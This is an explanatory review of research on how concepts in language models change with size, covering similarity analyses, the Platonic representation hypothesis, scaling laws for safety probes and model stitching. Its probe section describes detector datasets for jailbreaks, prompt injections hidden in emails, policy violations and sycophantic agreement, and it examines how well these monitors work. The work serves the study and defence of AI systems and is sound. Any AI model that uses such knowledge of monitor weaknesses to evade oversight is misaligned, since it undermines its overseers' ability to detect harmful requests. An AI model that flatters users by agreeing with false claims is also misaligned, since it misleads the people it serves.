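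Jiralerspong and Bricken compared only one pair of models of different sizes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Only the larger model had entries for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and for identifying itself as ChatGPT, which probably reflect how OpenAI trained it rather than its size. Comparing two sizes of the same family would remove most of the differences in training, but no published study seems to have done this with a corrected crosscoder. Even that comparison might not reveal splitting, because the three-entry dictionary for capitals still needs fewer active entries, and all three entries would end up in the shared group.

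## How concepts relate to one another in small and large models

A larger model can draw the same boundaries around a concept as a small model but relate it differently to other concepts. A small model might represent whales much like sharks, because both appear in texts about the sea, while a larger model represents whales more like cows, because both are mammals. Neither model has split the concept "whale", but if both learn that a disease can spread among cows, the larger one is more likely to predict that it can spread among whales. This is a form of reorganization, since the groups "sea animals" and "mammals" overlap but neither contains the other.

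### Comparing tables of similarities

The earlier comparison of Gemma 2 2B and 9B applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to dictionary entries. Researchers more often apply this method, which comes from neuroscience, directly to activations. With four concepts, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on text about whales, sharks, trout and cows, and record the activations for each concept.
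2. Within each model, calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of concepts. Four concepts form six pairs.
3. Correlate the six similarities from one model with the six from the other.

The numbers might look like this, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Shark, trout | 0.9 (1) | 0.8 (1) |
| Whale, shark | 0.8 (2) | 0.5 (3) |
| Whale, trout | 0.7 (3) | 0.4 (4) |
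| Whale, cow | 0.3 (4) | 0.7 (2) |
| Shark, cow | 0.2 (5) | 0.2 (5) |
| Trout, cow | 0.1 (6) | 0.1 (6) |

Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), which depends only on the ranks. For n pairs without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The models can have different numbers of activations, because every similarity compares two concepts within one model.

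Even with a seemingly high score of 0.83, the whale's nearest neighbor has changed from the shark to the cow. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the concepts are overall. If every similarity were half as large in a larger model, as might happen if its features were finer, ρ would still be 1.

Splitting is even harder to see, because the table has only one row for whales. The larger model could distinguish twenty species without any effect on the score, so similarity scores can rise with model size while individual concepts split. A researcher would have to add rows for the species to detect this. If the concept had split, killer whales and blue whales would be further apart but still closer to each other than to anything else, whereas a reorganization might put killer whales closer to sharks than to blue whales.

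### A reverse dictionary for 67 models

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 models with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to produce the word "moon". In this comparison, the prompt began with 24 other descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word. The researchers recorded the activations at the last arrow, just before the model answers. The concepts came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects, which gives over a million pairs of concepts for each model.

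Xu and colleagues then correlated each model's table with that of LLaMA3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Models whose tables were more similar to LLaMA3-70B's named more of the objects correctly (ρ = 0.87) and did better on a range of language and reasoning tests (ρ = 0.83). Models that named over 70% of the objects had similar tables. The tables of models that named fewer than 50% differed from those of the better models and from one another.

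If weak models had blurred versions of the same structure, their tables should still roughly resemble each other. The differences between their tables therefore suggest that the structure is reorganized, but the method could also produce these differences. When a model is about to answer "fork" to the description of a spoon, its activations probably represent a fork, but they are recorded in the row for spoons. A model that gets most answers wrong may have the wrong object in most of its rows, and models that make different mistakes will have different tables. The method therefore probably produces some of the correlation of 0.87. The correlation with other tests is harder to explain this way, although models that are weak at one task tend to be weak at others.

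The study also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because Xu and colleagues combined the number of parameters and the amount of training data into a single measure of complexity. Models that scored higher on this measure generally had tables more similar to LLaMA3-70B's. Qwen2-0.5B was an exception. It has only half a billion parameters but scored fairly high, presumably because it was trained on a lot of data, yet its table was not very similar to LLaMA3-70B's. More data may therefore not make up for a very small size.

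### The choice of yardstick

Using one large model to judge the others is somewhat circular. If large models share anything that small ones lack, even an error, larger models will score better. Xu and colleagues partly address this by comparing every pair of models, not just each model with LLaMA3-70B, and they found that the better models are similar to one another. But that similarity shows only that capable models agree.

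Xu and colleagues therefore also compared LLaMA3-70B, the model used as the yardstick, with people. In one test, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's similarities between objects predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and the best possible predictor about 68%, because people disagree with one another. The model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing. It did worst where people seemed to choose by color or texture, which are hard to learn from text.

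Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared 21 language models with Wikidata, a public database of facts. They took existing numerical representations of Wikidata entries, which place related entries close together, and fitted a rotation mapping each language model's representations onto these. They used 16,000 common words to fit the rotation and 4,000 others to test it. In the best case, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for over 60% of the test words, compared with about 1% by chance.

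Agreement with Wikidata rose with model size in every setting for the OPT and Pythia families, in about 90% of settings for BERT and in about 80% for GPT. Larger models have more activations, which could make a good fit easier, but the researchers reduced all representations to the same length before fitting the rotation. Wikidata is not fully independent of the models, because they were trained on many texts about the same facts. Still, the result makes it less likely that the similarities among larger models are only shared errors.

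Words with several meanings fitted less well. For the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters and one version of the Wikidata representations, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for 75% of words with one meaning and 61% of words with four or more. The method gives each word a single point, so it cannot detect whether a model separates the meanings of "bank" in context.

### Where larger models come closer to people

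A single score can also hide differences between kinds of concepts. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared models with people on ten dimensions of meaning: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 766 nouns and verbs on each dimension. "Marriage" received the highest rating for socialness and "father" the highest for animacy. Five models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated the same words with the same instructions.

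The similarity tables compared the ten dimensions with one another, and two dimensions counted as similar if the same words scored high on both. Larger models had tables closer to the human one. But space stood out most from the other dimensions in the human table, while animacy stood out more in the models' tables. When Hong and colleagues looked at each dimension separately, agreement with human ratings rose with model size for every dimension except emotion and animacy.

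They also measured the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to the recording. They then tested how well the human and model ratings explained how the listeners' activity followed the speaker's. Each model's ratings explained this about as well as the human ratings did, but not always in the same way. To measure the overlap between the two, they divided what the human ratings explained alone by what the human and model ratings explained together. This share rose with model size for every dimension except emotion and causality, and it was lowest for emotion. When they compared the overall patterns, animacy was furthest from the human result. Socialness also had one of the largest gaps, even though its overlap increased with model size.

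The study has some important limits:

- The ratings are answers to questions, so they may not reflect how the models represent these words internally.
- OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ordered them by outside estimates. The models also differ in their training.
- Some of the trend may come from one model. GPT-3.5's table was significantly less similar to the human one than each of the other four models' tables, which is only weak evidence of steady improvement with size.

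A flat trend could also mean that agreement was high from the start. That is unlikely for emotion in the brain data, where the overlap was lowest.

Many moral concepts depend on these dimensions. Whether an act is cruel depends on whether its target can suffer, who caused the suffering and how the people involved are related. Someone who learns that it is cruel to kick a dog will apply this to cats but not to footballs. A model that learns a rule from examples will probably also extend it to whatever it represents as similar to those examples. If larger models represent space and time more as people do, but not emotion and animacy, their higher average similarity to people is weak evidence that they will extend a rule about harm as people would.

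### The same reasoning in prose, code and mathematics

Larger models may also group texts more by content and less by form. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested this with 18 reasoning concepts, such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". They wrote three examples of each in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They then correlated each model's similarity table with two artificial ones, one in which texts are similar only if they express the same concept and another in which they are similar only if they have the same form.

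| | GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | Qwen2.5 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with same-concept table | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with same-form table | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy of probes across forms | 33% | 53% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Likely next tokens kept, English to mathematics | 71% | 68% | 65% | 73% | 68% |
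| Likely next tokens kept, English to Python | 22% | 22% | 19% | 22% | 16% |

For the third row, Yuan and Su trained a probe to recognize the 18 concepts in one form and tested it on another. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. For the last two rows, they replaced the activations on the last token of a text in mathematics or Python with those from the English version, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

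The first and third rows suggest that shared structure strengthens with size, but the largest model doesn't score highest, and GPT-2 XL is much older than the others as well as smaller. The two Qwen2.5 models are the only pair from one family, and the larger one scores higher on both measures. Larger Gemma models similarly seemed to merge features across the two Serbian scripts, even as paraphrases within one script overlapped less. However, form remains far more important than content in every model.

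The gap between English and Python does not shrink as models get larger. Yuan and Su think this is because code describes a procedure, while prose and mathematics state facts. The gap could also exist because code and prose end differently, so different tokens are likely to follow.

### Two peaks in a larger Llama

Studies like that of Xu and colleagues take each table from one layer, so they don't show how a model's concepts change across layers. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained probes on every layer of 3-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Some probes predicted properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible. Others predicted whether two objects are related, like a church and an organ, or whether an analogy is valid, like "a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

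In the smaller, 28-layer model, properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2–7, relations in layers 8–12 and analogies in layers 10–15. In the larger, 80-layer model, relations and analogies had two peaks, in layers 12–16 and 25–33. The second peak is at 31–41% of total depth, close to the smaller model's only peak for relations, at 29–43%, so the larger model's extra peak seems to be the earlier one.

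Bogdan suggests that the larger model may first work out a relation locally and then update it using the wider context. To test how models carry information forward, he added about 100 words of filler after the two objects and trained probes on the last word. The relation between the objects became clearer at that word during the dip, which fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. The larger model had also been trained further to follow instructions (an "Instruct" version), so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

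If size does explain the two peaks, increasing a model's size can change when it represents a relation without changing which relations it represents. The probes judged whether objects are related about equally well on both models, and did better on the larger model only for harder distinctions, such as which animals eat which foods.

### Convergence or alien concepts

Two general predictions bear on what happens as models become more capable. One is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Xu and colleagues summarize it, AI models will converge on a universal representation of reality, even if their designs, data and training objectives differ. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim about concepts.)

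The other comes from Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's conjecture that models go through several stages. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As models improve further, up to roughly human performance, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that, the concepts remain clear but become increasingly alien to people.

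Hubinger presented this as his own interpretation, but Olah commented on the post that it was "a pretty accurate description". Olah added that he expects alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who can grasp them, but to take more and more effort to understand. His evidence was that better image classifiers had clearer concepts than weaker ones. Daniel Filan replied that this evidence is weak because researchers did not know how the classifiers constructed these apparent concepts.

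The two predictions are compatible. Capable models could converge on concepts that are alien to people, in which case similarity between models would keep rising while similarity to people fell. Both predictions imply that agreement with people will mostly rise until models reach human level. The results from Wikidata and the human ratings fit this, so they don't favor either prediction.

Similarity between models is better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, but the results depend on how detailed the comparison is. Yuan and Su reduced each model's activations to the ten directions that best separate their 18 concepts and compared the models' tables. The tables of models from different families with 7 or 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.85–0.89, while GPT-2 XL's table correlated with those of the other models at only 0.77–0.82. This looks like convergence, at least in directions chosen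 to separate the concepts.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, found less agreement with a more detailed method. They clustered tokens by their activations, separately in each model, and scored how often two models match on whether a pair of tokens shares a cluster. This is close to comparing partitions directly. The Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters were strongly aligned with each other, but Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were only weakly aligned. Models in one family seem to keep much of the same organization across sizes, while models of equal size from different families can organize the same text quite differently.

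Even this score can miss splitting. Suppose a small model sorts 1,000 tokens into ten clusters of 100, and a larger model divides every cluster in half. The two clusterings differ only on the pairs that the larger model separated, or 5% of all pairs, so the score is 0.95 even though every concept has split. If the larger model instead forms ten new clusters, each with ten tokens from every old cluster, the score falls only to 0.82. Specht and colleagues allow tokens to belong partly to a cluster or to none, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these. But strong alignment within Qwen3 is compatible with a lot of splitting.

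Specht and colleagues also measured how much more English sentences shared clusters with their Mandarin translations than with mismatched sentences. This excess was nearly zero in GPT-2, and they take its dependence on training as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. GPT-2 is a weak counterexample because it learned mostly from English. The Qwen3 results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because the excess fell slightly as model size increased, from 0.049 to 0.043 to 0.039.

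Overall, the measurements support convergence in the broad structure of concepts, especially within a family, but not in the finer distinctions. They also fit the rising part of Olah's conjecture, as does the earlier finding that neurons shared between models become more selective as models grow. The part about alien concepts remains untested. The known disagreements with people mostly concern color, texture, emotion and animacy, where text-trained models probably lack information that people have. Alien concepts would instead make agreement rise and then fall, and none of these comparisons with people includes a model newer than GPT-4.1.

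## Safety probes on twenty models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Probes test one concept at a time, unlike similarity scores. Developers use them to detect things such as harmful requests while a model is in use, and must train new probes for every new model. Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe would work before training it. They trained probes for six concepts on 20 base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Seven were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other 13 came from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families.

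### Pairs that differ in a few words

Existing safety datasets are often too easy to show differences between model sizes, because a probe can do well on them with almost any model. On 14 public datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets, each with at least a million training examples, from minimal pairs.

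- **Truth** contains statements of 37 kinds, such as where someone was born or who directed a film. The answer in the false version is always true of someone or something else. The test uses kinds of statement that are absent from the training data.
- **Sycophancy** turns these statements into conversations. A user makes the claim, in one of ten ways ranging from a hesitant guess to an appeal to authority, and the assistant agrees. The reply is the same in both versions, and the label depends on whether the claim is false.
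- **Policy violation** shows the same content with two different rules. In one example, a user asks how to hack into an ex-partner's account and a chatbot offers a suggestion. This violates a rule against cybercrime but not one against physical harm.

The other three datasets pair a harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. In "general harm", the request stands alone. In "jailbreak", it is inside text meant to make a model comply. In "prompt injection", it is inside data that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

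Minimal pairs do not remove every shortcut. In one pair, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is either "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", and a reader can guess the answer without knowing who he is. A classifier that read one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names. Wu and Wei kept these statements in the test.

### Two kinds of probe

The simpler probe reads one layer at the last token. The other, which Wu and Wei call CC++, reads all layers and scores every token, then smooths the scores and returns the highest. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, almost 30 times as many as the last-token probe.

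Wu and Wei trained both probes with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and repeated each run three times with different samples. The last-token probe did better with few labels and CC++ with many. On truth, CC++ began to outperform the last-token probe at 10,000 labels in the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones.

### The error floor and the label law

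With a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe on truth fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. The seven errors lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

In the formula E(N) = A·N^(−α), N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as the lowest error that a probe on a model of that size can reach.

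With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and 0.5, the error of a random guess. For each model, Wu and Wei estimated how many labels the probe needs to cover half of that distance. The smallest model needed about 8,200 and the largest about 240. Since this number fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, they could describe all seven models with one more constant, B, which is 3,400. With D labels, the error is

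E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the distance that the probe has yet to cover. It is 1 without any labels and approaches 0 as labels are added. For 1,000 labels, the law gives:

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E(N) | 0.175 | 0.059 |
| D√N | 707 | 8,485 |
| Share of the distance left, B / (B + D√N) | 0.83 | 0.29 |
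| Predicted error | 0.44 | 0.18 |

At 1,000 labels, the two models differ by 0.26, but their floors differ by only about 0.12, so more than half of the difference would disappear with enough labels. A researcher who compared the models with 1,000 labels each might conclude that the small one hardly represents truth, when the main problem is a shortage of labels.

The label law's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 in the worst case. The probe on the largest model had reached an error of 0.15 by about 790 labels, fewer than the law predicts. The trend is also uneven, since the model with 7 billion parameters needed about twice as many labels to get halfway as the one with 3 billion.

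The extra layers in larger models give the CC++ probe more to read, but probably don't explain why its error falls. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On average over the six tasks, the error fell from the smaller model to the larger by as much as the power law predicts from the parameter counts alone.

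### Differences between families and tasks

The error fell with model size for every combination of task, family and probe, but at different rates. On the truth task, doubling the model size multiplied the CC++ error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Some of these differences may be noise. Wu and Wei had only two sizes of OLMo-3 and three of Ministral-3, and when they fitted the law to neighboring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57.

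The number of labels a probe needs also differs between families. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted laws imply that a probe gets halfway to its floor with about 140 labels in Qwen3.5 but 1,200 in Qwen2.5. This difference is larger than a 70-fold increase in parameters would produce within Qwen2.5, so size is a poor guide to how easily a probe finds a concept when comparing models from different families.

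For Qwen2.5, the six tasks compare as follows. The errors are calculated from the fitted power laws for CC++ at a million labels.

| Task | Effect of doubling the model | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | × 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sycophancy | × 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Truth | × 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Jailbreak | × 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Prompt injection | × 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
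| Policy violation | × 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Wu and Wei then fitted the laws to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next larger one. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Only 47% of predictions for the whole range of label counts were within 0.02.

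Neighboring sizes don't differ much, so predicting the error at the next size is fairly easy. Wu and Wei also tried a harder test, predicting the error for the Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters from the three smallest models. These predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for repeating the error of the largest of those three. The floor therefore seems to fall quite regularly with size within a family, whatever the reason.

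### What a lower floor could mean

A lower floor could mean that the larger model has learned more facts, that it represents the same concept more cleanly, or that it makes finer distinctions. Rough calculations show that any one of these alone could account for the whole improvement on truth.

Take knowledge first. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts in the test. The probe ranks statements about these facts correctly and gives all others the same middling score. It then orders a true and a false statement correctly unless the model knows neither fact, in which case it is right half the time. The error is

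½ · (1 − k)²

An error of 0.18 corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 to knowing 67%. If the largest model knows that many more facts, its concept of truth could be the same as the smallest model's.

A less noisy direction would have the same effect. If the probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, their centers are 1.3 standard deviations apart at an error of 0.18 and 2.2 apart at an error of 0.056. Cutting the noise by a little over 40%, for instance through less interference from other features, would be enough to reduce the error by that much.

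Finer distinctions in larger models could also explain the improvement. Suppose a small model represents both the US Army and the Marine Corps as "American military". Its representations of a true and a false statement about someone's service would then be identical, and the probe would do no better than chance. By the same arithmetic as for missing knowledge, this would account for the errors if the smallest model doesn't represent the relevant distinction in 60% of statements and the largest doesn't in 33%.

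The label records only whether a statement is true or false, so it can't show which explanation is right. It can also miss a split. If a smaller model has one direction for false statements and a larger model has three perpendicular ones for different kinds of falsehood, a probe that points along the sum of the three still detects them all, so the floor need not change.

### Evidence for more knowledge or a cleaner direction

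The sycophancy data partly test whether larger models do better because they know more. Wu and Wei kept only facts that a chatbot version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model judged correctly in both true and false forms. Error still fell faster with model size on sycophancy than on truth. If the smallest model already knows these facts, extra knowledge can't explain that improvement.

However, the filter may have let through many lucky guesses. Only about one pair in eight passed, and a model that answered "yes" at random to 85% of the statements would pass about as many. So some of the improvement on sycophancy could still come from knowledge.

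The evidence for a cleaner direction is somewhat better. Larger models needed fewer labels even though their probes had more weights to fit, which suggests that the concept stands out more in their activations. The choice of probe also mattered less in larger models. With a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe on truth by 0.08 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 in the two largest. One layer at one token contains nearly everything CC++ can find in the large models, while some of the information in the smallest is in other layers or tokens.

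A simple probe exaggerates the effect of model size. Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 multiplied the error on truth by 0.82 with the last-token probe and by 0.86 with CC++. However, there was little sign that small models encode the information in a form that linear probes can't detect. Replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network changed AUROC by an average of only 0.001 to 0.004.

Training can lower a probe's error without adding parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model. Training the model to answer as an assistant lowered it further, to 0.096. This later training probably adds few facts, so a cleaner direction seems a likelier cause than new knowledge. But the statements were all formatted as chat messages, which the base model may have handled less well.

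Larger models probably know more of the facts and represent truth more cleanly, but the truth task provides almost no evidence about whether they also divide truth into finer concepts.

### Judging the same content by different rules

The policy task comes closest to testing fine distinctions. Both examples in a pair contain the same harmful content, so a general direction for harm doesn't help. The probe has to detect whether the content falls under the particular rule.

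In Qwen2.5, this task benefited least from size of the six. Doubling model size multiplied its error by 0.89, compared with 0.75 for general harm. If larger models improved mainly by making finer distinctions, this task should have benefited most. The slope was even flatter in some other families. In Gemma-4, α was only 0.04, so a doubling lowered the error by about 3%.

The power law also fitted less well. The measured errors for Qwen2.5 deviated from it by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect the labels are the cause, since they come from a mixture of human votes, categories listed in the original datasets and judgments by language models.

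Wrong labels would also make the slope look too flat. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, a true error e appears as

ε + (1 − 2ε) · e

A larger model can reduce the true error e but not the label noise ε. Wu and Wei also fitted a curve that allows for a constant minimum error, and estimated this minimum at 0.002, with an upper limit of 0.023. If 2.3% of the policy violation labels are wrong, each doubling of model size multiplies the true error by about 0.86, the same as for truth. This much label noise could explain why policy violation probes improve more slowly than truth probes, but not why they improve so much more slowly than general harm probes.

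The task has two other weaknesses as a test of granularity. The probe may fail because the model has trouble applying a written rule, even if it represents the content in fine detail. Many of the distinctions are also broad enough that a model with quite broad concepts could make them, such as telling cybercrime from physical harm. Separating economic crime from white-collar crime, which are distinct categories in one of the source datasets, would be a harder test, but Wu and Wei report only one error figure for all pairs of rules combined. The flat slope is therefore weak evidence against finer distinctions in larger models.

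### Earlier probes for truth, space and time

Researchers had already noticed that probes work better on larger models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted each model's activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by wording, such as whether they contained "eighty".

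True and false statements separated in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The direction therefore seems to have represented whether the first number was larger, regardless of which comparison the statement made. In the largest model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction, as expected if it represents truth.

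The middle and largest models apparently both have a direction for truth, but it is more prominent in the largest. In the plots, which show only the most prominent directions, "81 is larger than 54" and "81 is smaller than 54" fall on the same side in the middle model and on opposite sides in the largest one. This looks like reorganization, but probes trained on both kinds of statement also worked well on the middle model, with over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

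Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent increasingly general concepts. That is almost the opposite of splitting, because one concept of truth replaces several narrower substitutes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend with negation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and five for Llama-3.1-70B. They also beat chance on four for Llama-3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, so better training can apparently substitute for size.

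*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names, as well as the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. For places around the world, the probes explained 0.88 of the variance in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 0.91 in the largest. For places in New York City, the share rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The larger gain for New York could mean that large models have more detailed maps, or only that the largest model has learned the locations of more of these places, most of which are obscure.

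Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that a probe can make a model's representation of geography look more detailed than it is. Suppose a model represents only which country a place is in. The probe can learn the latitude and longitude of each country's center and assign them to every place in that country. The probe would score well on a world map, even though the model doesn't represent where places are within countries.

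To check for this, they left one country at a time out of training. A measure of ranking error, on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for the smallest model and to 0.16 for the largest. The probes still did far better than chance on the missing countries, so the models probably represent more than country membership. But on this test, the largest model was hardly better than the smallest.

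### Probes for narrower concepts

A direct test would train probes for the parts of a concept as well as the whole. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes for kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hate. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weights in all but one layer.

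The negative examples were all harmless text, and a general direction for harm is enough to separate any kind of harm from harmless text. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has only one coarse concept of harm. A probe would have to compare scams with data theft to show whether the model distinguishes them. Each probe was also trained on only ten harmful prompts, and the only other model tested was Qwen2 7B, so the study doesn't show an effect of size.

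Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, made more demanding comparisons among agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and flattery. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for flattery was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

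The same pattern appeared in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In three of the models, steering vectors could also change one behavior with much less effect on the others. A model with 4 billion parameters already separates behaviors that people often call by one name, so the separation doesn't seem to require a very large model.

However, the two kinds of agreement need not be separate features. Suppose a model has one direction for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction of equal length for whether the user's claim is correct. Agreement with true claims then lies along the sum of the two directions, and agreement with false claims lies along their difference. The sum and the difference are also perpendicular, so these two general features could produce the result in the later layers.

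### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would combine the narrow concepts of these studies with Wu and Wei's range of models and labels. At every model size, it would need one probe that separates harmful from harmless requests and others that separate one kind of harm from another, such as scams from data theft, so that both sides share the coarse label "harmful". The probes would need minimal pairs and enough labels to get close to their floors.

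A probe on a small model may separate harmful from harmless requests with low error, but scams from data theft with an error near 0.5. If the second error falls sharply in larger models while the first hardly changes, the larger models have gained a distinction within harm. If both errors start well below 0.5 and shrink at similar rates, the small model already made the distinction, and the larger ones only represent it more cleanly. To limit the role of knowledge, the examples should depend only on facts that the smallest model can reliably recall, tested with several questions per fact to rule out lucky guesses.

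Distinguishing splitting from reorganization also requires harmless requests. Researchers could test a probe trained to find scams among harmful requests on harmless requests about money, such as how to write an honest sales letter. If the probe responds to these only in the larger models, their new feature is probably about persuasion or money in general, including harmless uses.

Existing data would be enough for part of this. Wu and Wei's policy dataset already labels its content by category, so researchers could leave out the written rules and train probes on all seven Qwen2.5 models to separate neighboring categories, such as economic crime and white-collar crime.

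## Moving features and steering directions from a smaller model to a larger one

A probe or steering vector from one model can't be used directly in another. But if a larger model also represents a smaller model's concepts, a simple translation between their activations should make the smaller model's directions usable in the larger one. Researchers have tried this with dictionaries, probes and steering vectors. This approach differs from training the larger model on a smaller model's labels, which changes the larger model. If a translated direction works, the larger model has something that corresponds to the smaller model's feature. Failure may mean that the larger model represents the concept differently or that the translation is poor.

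### One map up and one map down

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of models from the same family. In model stitching, the early layers of one model process a text, a map translates their activations, and the later layers of the other model finish the computation.

Chen and colleagues used affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant. If x is the small model's activations on a token and y is the large model's, the two maps are

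up(x) = xP + p

down(y) = yQ + q

Training adjusts both maps together to minimize the sum of four squared errors:

‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + ‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + ‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activations, and the last two measure how much is lost when activations are mapped to the other model and back. The maps are trained on ordinary web text without concept labels.

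Chen and colleagues tested the maps by measuring how well the combined models predict the next token. The percentages compare each combined model's loss with that of the model that finishes the computation.

| Next-token loss | GPT-2 small and medium | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.07 | 3.60 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 2.77 | 3.14 | 2.36 |
| Small model first, mapped up | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
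| Large model first, mapped down | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| Large model, mapped down and back up | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Mapping up looks worse in all three pairs, and much worse for Gemma, as splitting would produce. Suppose again that a small model has one direction for capitals and a large model has three perpendicular ones of length 1, for abbreviations (50% of capitalized tokens), code constants (30%) and shouting (20%). Mapping down is easy because the map can send all three directions to the small model's one. But the small model has the same activations for "NASA" and "GO AWAY", so a map up has to give both the same translation. The translation with the smallest average squared error is a blend of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 along the three directions, which misses 62% of the squared length of the large model's activations on capitals.

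Concepts that only the large model has would cause the same asymmetry, so the asymmetry doesn't show whether the large model splits the small model's concepts or adds new ones. Reorganizing concepts would cause errors in both directions. The errors in mapping from the large model to the small one are not negligible, even though the first half of the computation then comes from the better model. Some of what the small model represents therefore seems hard to read from the large one, at least with an affine map.

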